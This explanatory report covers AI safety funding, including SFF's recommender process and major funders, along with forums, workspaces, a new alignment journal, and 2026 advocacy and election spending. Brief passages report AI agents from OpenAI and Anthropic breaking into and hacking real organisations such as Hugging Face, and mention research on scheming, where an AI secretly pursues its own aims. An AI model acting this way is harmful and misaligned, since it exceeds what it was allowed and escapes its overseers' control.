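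The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a panel to allocate grants. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each of twelve recommenders stated how much good every further dollar would do for each applicant, and Tallinn stated how much he valued letting each recommender direct another dollar. Software uses these values to hand out the money in small steps. At each step, the next dollars go to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the applicant that recommender values most.

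In the simplest version, a recommender gives two numbers per applicant: the value of the first dollar, v₀, and the total D at which more money would do no good. The value of the next dollar, once the applicant has received x, is:

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/D)

Suppose Ana and Ben have $600,000 to allocate between a laboratory, a course and a policy group.

| Applicant | Ana: v₀ | Ana: D | Ben: v₀ | Ben: D |
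| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory | 10 | $500,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
| Course | 5 | $250,000 | 4 | $200,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | none | 9 | $300,000 |

In this simplified example, the funder trusts both people equally. They take turns placing $100,000, and each considers what the other has already given. The middle columns show how the person whose turn it is values the next dollar.

| Turn | Chooser | Laboratory | Course | Policy group | Money goes to |
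| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ana | 10 | 5 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 2 | Ben | 3 | 4 | 9 | Policy group |
| 3 | Ana | 8 | 5 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 4 | Ben | 2 | 4 | 6 | Policy group |
| 5 | Ana | 6 | 5 | 0 | Laboratory |
| 6 | Ben | 1 | 4 | 3 | Course |

The laboratory gets $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the course $100,000. Ben can't gain influence by multiplying all his numbers by ten, because the software compares them only with each other. The policy group gets money even though Ana thinks it is worthless. It would get nothing if Ana and Ben both had to agree. If the funder trusted only Ana, the laboratory would get $400,000 and the course $200,000.

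The real results show the same pattern. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received recommendations for about $1.6 million. The six recommenders on SFF's main track accounted for $46,000 of that, and the three on its "Freedom Track", including Zvi Mowshowitz, accounted for the rest. Giving individual recommenders this much influence protects unusual projects from a cautious committee, but it also lets a mistaken enthusiast fund a bad one. SFF partly balances this with a simulated recommender that averages everyone's views. It accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI, a research non-profit.

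Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Two of the main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, help lead MIRI. Recommenders have to declare conflicts, and the others vote on whether the conflicted recommender should stand aside.

### Who gives how much

The table combines funders' own figures with rough public estimates and leaves out several smaller funders. Some money may appear twice, because funders also give to or through each other.

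| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Method or scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Programme staff |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly advises large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $20–40 million | Panel of recommenders |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Includes misuse and AI welfare |
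| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Academic research |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Delegated budgets |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million | SFF's method, four times a year |

Coefficient accounts for about 71% of the 2025 total and 56% of the 2026 total (using $30 million for SFF). The drop depends largely on the OpenAI Foundation figure, which is a guess based on its plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Coefficient's lead is still large, and its biggest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is more than four times SFF's entire 2025 round.

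Funders rarely publish a split by activity. Coefficient Giving says its $351 million in funding covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and gives no separate figure for policy or advocacy. If that total includes all of the $150 million its capacity-building team gave away in 2025, fieldbuilding took at least 43%. Coefficient's recent grants include over $70 million for Redwood and $68 million for the forecasting group Epoch AI. Kairos, a fieldbuilding group, received $50 million for two years.

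SFF publishes the amount of every grant but sorts grants by cause. In 2025, about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, two clear cases of advocacy, were recommended for a combined $1.3 million, or under 4% of the round. Advocacy's full share is higher because other grantees mix research with campaigning. The Action Fund's grant was separate from the Center for AI Safety's because US law limits how much charities can lobby.

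Governments now fund this research too. The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, began in July 2025 with over £15 million and has since reached £27 million, with 60 projects in its first set of awards. Canada's part is four university projects at $165,000 each for a year, including one on estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The Alignment Project's backers also include Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, whose models the AI Security Institute tests.

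AI companies also pay through the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with several philanthropists. It has raised over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. An independent institute ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum, which the same four companies founded, now runs the fund. Companies probably spend far more on their own safety teams, but these totals exclude that money.

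### Eligibility as a definition

Applicants have to fit a funder's idea of AI safety, whatever their own definition is. In *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of "ambitious AI safety initiatives", Coefficient Giving seeks people to create "the research, technologies, and institutions that will help humanity navigate" the risks of transformative AI. It compares these institutions with aviation's accident investigators and finance's auditors. The call covers many kinds of work, so someone who starts an auditing body qualifies without doing research. But it covers a narrower range of harms, and a study of racial bias in pretrial detention software would be hard to fit within it.

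The Alignment Project sets its scope differently. The UK AI Security Institute describes alignment research as work on making AI do what people intend without causing harm, and on keeping people in charge of it. This description doesn't require a catastrophe, but it excludes the auditing body. The Future of Life Institute's definition of AI existential safety is similar, but the institute explicitly presents it as a definition.

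The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) rules also exclude some people for practical reasons. An independent researcher needs a charity willing to receive the money for them, and a for-profit company outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia may face stricter conditions. In 2026 SFF added rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, so its total funding is becoming a less accurate measure of money for AI safety.

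SFF has also tried a wider definition of the field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who argued for a pluralist field in "AI Safety for Everyone", were two of the three recommenders on its 2025 Fairness Track. The track's recommendations, which included $170,000 for a responsible-AI laboratory at Cornell University, totaled $1.8 million. That was about 5% of the round and less than the $2 million to $4 million SFF had expected. A funder that tries a broad definition won't allocate much money under it unless it also trusts the people who hold that definition.

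### Whether money leads research

Some critics worry that funders decide what researchers study. A 2026 dataset offers a way to check, by listing 323 events between 2005 and June 2026 in 18 research directions. It includes 79 grants worth $763.6 million. The compiler compared each direction's grants with the number of preprints that contain its keywords:

gap = papers in the direction / (papers per dollar across the field × dollars for the direction)

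A gap of 1 means that a direction has as many papers as expected from its funding. Interpretability, which had only about $1 million in grants, had a gap of 37. Governance had more money than expected from its number of papers. The compiler concludes that money and research are systematically mismatched.

The figure of 37 is unreliable because the 79 "grants" are not all individual grants. SFF's $144 million is the sum of six yearly totals, and its 2025 round alone had more than 80 recipients. SFF probably funded some interpretability work that doesn't appear under that heading. The dataset also counts as AI control about $20 million that Coefficient gave Redwood in 2021 and 2022, although Redwood was running an interpretability bootcamp around that time. Moving a tenth of that money to interpretability would cut the figure from 37 to about 13.

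The figures for governance funding have a similar problem. The compiler reports that this funding grew 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, but the series leaves out 2019. That year Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, committed $55 million to found CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The dataset includes that grant elsewhere.

Totals also can't show whether money or research came first. The dates of particular cases are more useful, and they show both orders. Money came first at CSET, because the grant created the centre. In evaluations, research seems to have come first. Specialist groups were testing models by 2023, while the dataset has no grants for evaluations before 2024 and then about $97 million. But Canadian, Australian and European government bodies account for $66 million of that, and the earlier groups must have had some funding that is missing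 from the dataset.

Company budgets probably mattered more than grants in the growth of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. Papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became a standard part of commercial products. A better test of the effect of grants would be to date every grant in a research direction and compare the number of papers before and after the first large one.

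### Few funders and few judges

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which depended on a cryptocurrency exchange, announced about $160 million in giving. It had paid about $19 million to named AI safety projects by the time the exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients had to return money. Coefficient's money is much more secure, but organisations that have done nothing wrong could still close if it decided to stop funding them.

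Coefficient has responded by bringing in more donors. Its chief executive reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all causes (Berger 2026). This spreads the financial risk, but it does little for a project that Coefficient's staff dislike, because the same staff still recommend the grants. SFF's matching pledges, which made up $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations, do more to address that problem because other donors have to decide that a project is worth supporting.

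A grantee with several funders can still depend on the largest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and says that diverse funding helps protect research independence. SFF's share was at most $919,000, and over three-quarters of that depended on matching donations. Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund each divided a fairly small budget among many projects. Most of the $30 million therefore probably came from Coefficient.

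Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quotes Berger as saying that philanthropy has a natural role in creating guardrails for AI, partly because "you don't necessarily want" companies "regulating themselves". More donors may be coming, but many of them could hold their wealth in AI company shares, which would bring some of the same conflict of interest into philanthropy.

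Another criticism is that funders favour work that is easy to judge. Applicants usually have to spot a problem, design a project and show that they can run it. A grantmaker with little time will find a familiar team easier to assess. Coefficient tries to correct this by looking for gaps itself, but that gives its own view of the field even more weight. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, separates proposing a project from running it. It pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes, even if the writer doesn't want to run the project, and then helps find someone who does.

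Coefficient says its main shortage is people, not money. If it still has about 33 AI grantmakers, $1 billion a year is roughly $30 million each. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been an SFF recommender, challenged Coefficient's claim in a May 2026 comment on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He named five organisations, including MATS and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary recommenders allocate millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

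The employee who wrote the essay gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short:

- It wants money from other funders.
- Its extra work would be useful but below Coefficient's standard.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant.
- It is waiting for staff to look at it again.

The first two are good reasons not to give more. The last two support Alexander's argument, because a quick top-up for a trusted grantee shouldn't need much new research. The stronger part of the reply is that most new staff time would go into planning and finding founders, which takes far longer than answering applications.

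The shortage also depends on who Coefficient is willing to hire. The employee said several successful grantmakers had joined straight from university or graduate school. A reader pointed out that all of them had been at Harvard or Oxford.

Applicants also complain about slow decisions. A full SFF round takes six to eight months, so SFF lets trusted individuals approve "speculation grants", which most organisations receive within a month of approval. These advances can exceed what the panel later recommends. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety received an advance of about $434,000, and the panel later recommended $289,000.

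Coefficient has shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Speed helps when a founder has another job offer or a problem is urgent, but it leaves less time to find a project's weaknesses. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the faster decisions have been worse.

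## What platforms, workspaces and shared tools do

Grantmakers also pay for things that many projects share, such as forums, desks and software. This platform work is easy to overlook because the results appear under other people's names. For example, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, hosted the team behind the emergent misalignment paper, but only the authors get credit when papers are counted.

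### Places to publish and argue

LessWrong is a public forum where many alignment researchers post their work, sometimes before it appears anywhere else. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller, more selective offshoot. Lightcone, the non-profit that also runs the Lighthaven venue, builds both and depends partly on donations. The Alignment Forum's developers wanted leading researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to learn from them. Twenty years earlier they might have put the effort into a journal or conference, but they expected review on a forum to be faster and more thorough.

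Forums are faster than conferences. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in the rest of the world. It is less clear whether forums are more thorough. The founders of the new Alignment Journal say that feedback on forums and preprints is extremely uneven, and that often only the most popular work gets deep review from experts. When someone posted the abstract and introduction of *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* on LessWrong, the post drew three short comments, all about its writing or formatting, although the paper was about communities like LessWrong's and readers there presumably had opinions about its argument.

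Anyone can read LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally isn't enough. This rule probably keeps the discussion focused, but it means established academics have to prove themselves on a website they may not respect. LessWrong also has posts about transhumanism, and its users have endorsed unsupported claims about how AI systems will make decisions. David Krueger has warned that such claims lead some academics to think LessWrong users are very confident about subjects they barely understand.

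Counts of a forum's posts, readers and votes mostly measure popularity. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users whose earlier posts scored well, so a high score partly reflects the approval of established members. The site's effect on careers is hard to separate from the effect of its writers. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, more respondents credited Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing than credited LessWrong, where much of it appeared.

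### Places to work and meet

Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) provide desks, event space and contact with others in the field. 80,000 Hours counts both as fieldbuilding because they help people make connections and find opportunities. It names Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the funders of such projects. The organisations that run these spaces choose whom to admit, so a few staff can affect who meets whom.

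Workshops and conferences do something similar for a few days at a time. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* who runs online programmes noticed that its career stories often involved personal encouragement at a workshop or another in-person event, and wondered how to offer more of this online. Workshops are less useful as places to publish. The Alignment Journal's founders say they sometimes support good research, but filter poorly for quality, cost a lot to attend and don't provide the formal publications that academic careers require.

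Organisers can easily count guests and occupied desks. Measuring what a workspace added is much harder, because two researchers who start a project over lunch at Constellation might have met anyway. A fairer test would compare people who got a desk with similar applicants who just missed one.

### Tools that others build on

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, open-source software for testing AI models. The British government funds the institute's work on it, and anyone can download and change the software. A test in Inspect combines a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them and a rule for scoring the answers. A team that uses Inspect doesn't have to write all of this from scratch, and other teams can run the same test on different models. But a mistake in a popular scoring rule could affect many people's results.

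Someone has to decide who uses shared computing power, because a chip running one researcher's experiment isn't available for another's. The Center for AI Safety does this for its free cluster. The number of labs using the cluster is a reasonable measure of its usefulness, although some of them might have found computing power elsewhere.

Counting the published evaluations that used a piece of software would be more informative than counting its downloads, because one download can serve a whole company and automated systems may download the same package every day. This count would still miss the tests that companies keep private.

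### Why platforms are hard to classify

A software library can be a research result if it contains a new way to test models, but fixing its bugs is routine work. The same person may do both in a week, so anyone doing a headcount has to split that person's time between the two categories or assign them to the one that takes up most of it.

Forums are hard to classify for a different reason. LessWrong's moderators and developers don't produce research findings by running the site, but their rules affect what its users treat as good research. The Alignment Forum's membership rule is effectively a test of expertise. Counting forum staff as researchers would be misleading, but an account of how the field reaches its conclusions would be incomplete without them.

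80,000 Hours and the Center for AI Safety classify workspaces and computing as fieldbuilding instead of giving them a separate category. This makes sense if the aim is to describe their effect, since both equip the field. But a funder may want to distinguish a computing cluster from a course, because a course mostly adds people to the field, while a cluster mostly helps people already in it.

### A study of the community

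Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who worked together at Princeton, studied the social, intellectual and organisational practices that develop and maintain the AI safety community, including its use of platforms. Their paper appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the academic journal First Monday. They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single epistemic community, which they define as one with "clearly-defined shared values and methods of knowledge production".

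Shazeda Ahmed says in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund to find out who did AI safety work. Many of the people they noticed came from computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. These people also shared a reading list, which included Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ahmed has also interviewed people in the field, and the same group worked on a second study of what alignment researchers do in practice, according to Princeton CITP.

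*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evening. Eventually the student realises that the community behind these choices is also influencing companies, universities, the media and politicians. Ahmed and her colleagues traced this sort of influence through four practices:

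- **Forums and career advice.** Researchers post work on forums without peer review, and a sense of urgency leads others to build on it quickly. 80,000 Hours told readers that AI risk was important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs where they could work on it.
- **Forecasting.** Platforms such as Metaculus collect predictions about when very capable AI will arrive. If people expect it within three years, a ten-year research project looks much less attractive.
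- **Research papers.** These turn the community's moral concerns into technical problems and proposed solutions.
- **Prize competitions.** A sponsor picks a question and offers money for the best answer. Entrants who don't win have also spent time on the sponsor's question, and some may be new to the field.

The researchers think these practices reinforce each other. This seems plausible, since a forecast can make a problem look urgent, a prize can draw people to it, and a forum can spread the results.

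### The worry about insularity

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, asked Ahmed about the community's insularity. Ahmed was also interested in how its ideas reach outsiders. For example, the FTX Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to take time off teaching to do research. Ahmed says they saw this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideology behind the money. She had also met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

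Ahmed worries that a small group's views can look like expert consensus. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says roughly a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from AI safety. Philanthropists also pay for fellowships that place journalists in major newsrooms, and some of those journalists arrive with the AI safety community's assumptions.

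She sees value in some of the community's work. On *Overthink* she agreed with a friend that things could "get weird really soon", and she described watermarking chatbot text as valuable. But she wants prominent figures to say what the world will have lost if they are wrong, including money, time and careers.

A study of this kind can describe how ideas spread, but it can't establish whether they are true. It also can't show that forums or prizes caused people's beliefs, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the forums. Starting with the FTX Future Fund probably made effective altruism look more central to safety research as a whole than it is. Most of the safety papers in the 2026 conference count had no confirmed link to the field's known organisations or funders.

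The study can't show that this community is unusually insular either, because Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth. In Roytburg and Miller's co-author network, safety researchers wrote with each other only slightly more than ethics researchers did. The special issue has a similar weakness, because its contributors reviewed each other's papers. Its editors told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had discouraged criticism of the computing community. The editors may have been right, but people with a broadly similar outlook still did at least some of the reviewing.

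### Replies from the field

Many people in AI safety acknowledge that the field is insular, and some defend this as efficient. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Krueger reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, or they were too busy and didn't want to.

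These reasons are understandable for an individual, but acting on them has drawbacks for the field. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Other researchers criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared this work to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when researchers saw what they hoped to see. They also pointed out that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon. The critics want more rigorous studies because they take the risk seriously.

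Transformer's own article is some evidence that the field tolerates criticism, since Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents have also weakened the charge that the community's fears are purely speculative. They were real cases of losing control over an AI agent, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

### A journal and an association

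By autumn 2026, the Alignment Journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the journal's first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support. The journal's eight senior editors, who include professors at MIT and Stanford, have the final say on what it publishes. In its first announcement, the journal said it would pay reviewers, attribute their reviews and have them write a summary of each paper. This could attract experts who have no reason to comment on a forum.

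A submission to the journal has to be correct, offer some insight into intelligent systems and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim must still matter if readers forget the particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" could qualify. The journal also invites negative results, such as refutations of published work.

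Applying these rules to familiar work in the field suggests how narrow the scope is. The decisions below are guesses, made without considering that most of this work has already appeared elsewhere.

| Work | Likely decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Unclear | A research agenda needs a strong technical or conceptual contribution |
| CheatBench | Reject | The journal declines benchmark papers |
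| The emergent misalignment experiment | Unclear | The journal wants rigorous studies of misalignment, but not tests of a model's behaviour without a conceptual advance |
| Training methods found by Anthropic's agents | Probably reject | The journal declines unprincipled methods judged mainly by performance |
| Silva's study of how safety research treats racism | Reject for now | The journal is unlikely to review work on ethics, governance or social effects |

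The journal is this narrow partly to protect its reputation. Jess Riedel, one of the two managing editors, wrote that even a slight perception of "softness" could hurt the journal early on. Separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical work might help, but he thought they would be difficult to get right at a new journal.

The journal may not do much to reduce insularity at first. Authors have to post a preprint under their own names before they submit, so reviewers will usually know whose work they are judging. In a small field, that could favour well-known people.

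The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which has held conferences since 2025, is the closest thing the field has to a learned society. It deliberately brings safety, ethics and alignment together, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of the divide between them to its members. A researcher who audits lending software for racial bias could reasonably present the results there, but would have little chance of publishing them in the Alignment Journal.

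## How advocacy tries to change decisions

Advocates put pressure on the people who can decide whether AI companies are audited, because even a convincing study of audits may not lead any company to agree to one. Some target the companies, while others target legislators or the public, whose opinion legislators worry about.

### From an idea to a law

Policy researchers try to find out what a rule would do, and they should be willing to report that it would do harm. Public educators explain a subject so that people can form their own opinions. Advocates already want a particular decision. Many organisations do more than one of these. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, has "research" in its name but also supports mandatory audits for every company that builds the most advanced models, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing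 AI’s worst harms* (2026).

In July 2026, six members of the House of Representatives from both parties turned the audit idea into a bill, the Frontier Act. Its requirements would depend on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new official in the Commerce Department could license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

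The Frontier Act soon had little time left to pass. When Congress returned in mid-September, the House had four working days left before the election campaign, and none of its AI proposals looked close to becoming law, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. In early December, AP still described AI regulation as a job for the next Congress. If the Frontier Act doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

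California got further with a related idea. On 9 September, its governor signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. OpenAI announced its support at about the same time, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The announcement came too late to affect the legislature's vote. Later that month, the largest AI companies promised in the White House accord to use outside auditors, but the promise is voluntary.

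### Appeals to the public

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Over 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered the statement. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill with a permanent ban, though their announcement doesn't show that the signatures persuaded them.

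Other groups, such as PauseAI and Stop the AI Race, organise protests. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who leads Stop the AI Race, went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. His group marched in San Francisco three times in 2026 and joined a national walkout in October.

| Date in 2026 | Reported turnout in San Francisco | Main demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Nearly 200 (Trazzi's figure) | Each company commits to pausing if the others do |
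| 11 July | About 400, or "over 200" | The same |
| 20 October | No figure | Freeze rapid AI development and pass better laws |
| 14 November | About 150 | The US and China agree a treaty banning superintelligence |

The July figures come from Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, and the gap between them shows how rough crowd counts are. The demands also changed. By November the marchers were addressing presidents Trump and Xi, who were about to meet, and organisers had announced gatherings in about 20 cities, according to Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026). Researchers had already done some work on the treaty idea. In May, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft modelled on the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

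The October walkout had much broader support. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) describes it as a nationwide protest. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists partners including a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March. Most of these groups formed for other reasons, so people may have walked out over jobs or data centres rather than extinction. A large coalition can put more pressure on politicians, but its members may disagree about which concessions to accept.

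No company had directly answered Trazzi's demand by July, though his group's website cites a January interview in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied "I think so" to a question about a collective pause. In September, Hassabis, Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call to slow down. This was close to what the marchers wanted but was not the public commitment they had asked for, and the companies had other reasons to worry by then.

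### Pressure on companies

Trazzi's demand is conditional because a company that slows down alone may lose its lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one slows down, it scores 0 and its rival scores 4. Whatever the other does, each company scores higher by racing, so both race and score 1. A promise to slow down only if the other does removes the risk of scoring 0, leaving a choice between 3 and 1. But the promise works only if each company can check that the other has slowed down.

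In "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. A copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment.

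The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves, which may be why the letter is so short. Fewer executives would probably have signed a more specific request.

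OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying it hoped to contribute to work on the tools. A week after the letter came out, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). In September he and a Republican colleague announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, but that bill is about tracking and controlling AI agents. Gottheimer's statement began with the companies' models hacking real organisations, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in only a week before the letter, so it is hard to say how much the letter added.

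Employees had a clearer effect on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that opposes strict AI regulation. He dropped a plan to give another $25 million after strong objections from OpenAI staff, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Staff are well placed to apply this kind of pressure because a company would struggle to replace them.

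### Persuading legislators

Campaign groups such as ControlAI brief legislators on the risks of advanced AI. Outsiders rarely learn what was said or whether it changed a vote, but the reaction to a public warning is easier to follow. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Within days, a Republican congresswoman called for a special session on AI, a Democratic senator called for urgent talks with China, and Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing.

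Congress had heard warnings from AI company staff before, but the Business Times found a broader reaction this time. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, thought most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That would help explain why one person's resignation got more attention than a letter from 1,134 people. Congress also had more to worry about by September, including new reports on the Hugging Face attack and an election eight weeks away.

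Legislators also pressure each other. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws called the recent hacks "a warning shot". By then, two of the best-known writers of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, were running for Congress.

### Spending on elections

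Much of the money in American elections goes through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these groups fought over AI regulation in 2026. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has funding from Anthropic and Amodei, says it spent more than $63 million. Leading the Future, whose donors include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million.

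Their biggest fight was over one seat in New York. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, ran in the Democratic primary in June and lost. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. Sledge analysed campaign finance records for the Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores.

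A campaign can lose a vote and still change what donors and other politicians do next. Bores thinks the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI". There is some support for this, because Brockman's employees objected and safety advocates mobilised after Bores's defeat.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of the general election races in November. One exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future and its allies spent over $4 million on a Republican who lost in a strongly Republican state. Wiener and Rutinel both won with Public First's help.

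The elections made a federal law more likely but did not make it easy to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects Democrats to have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans. Wiblin therefore suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as protecting companies' models from theft by China.

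### What an American charity may do

Tax law limits how much of this work a charity can do. An American charity (a "501(c)(3)", after its section of the tax code) can't campaign for or against candidates. It can lobby, but under the ordinary rule this can't be a "substantial part" of its activities, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* explains. The rule doesn't define "substantial". A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe 5% of that year's lobbying spending, according to the IRS, the US tax authority. Managers who knowingly approved the spending may owe another 5%.

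Most charities can choose a clearer test based only on spending. The middle column shows the rates in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, and the last column applies them to a charity that spends $2 million a year on its charitable purposes.

| Part of the year's spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Charity spending $2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
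| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| The rest | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total | At most $1 million | $250,000 |

This charity could spend 12.5% of its money on lobbying. The share falls as a charity grows, because the dollar limit stops rising once spending reaches $17 million. A charity that spends $100 million can spend only 1% of that on lobbying.

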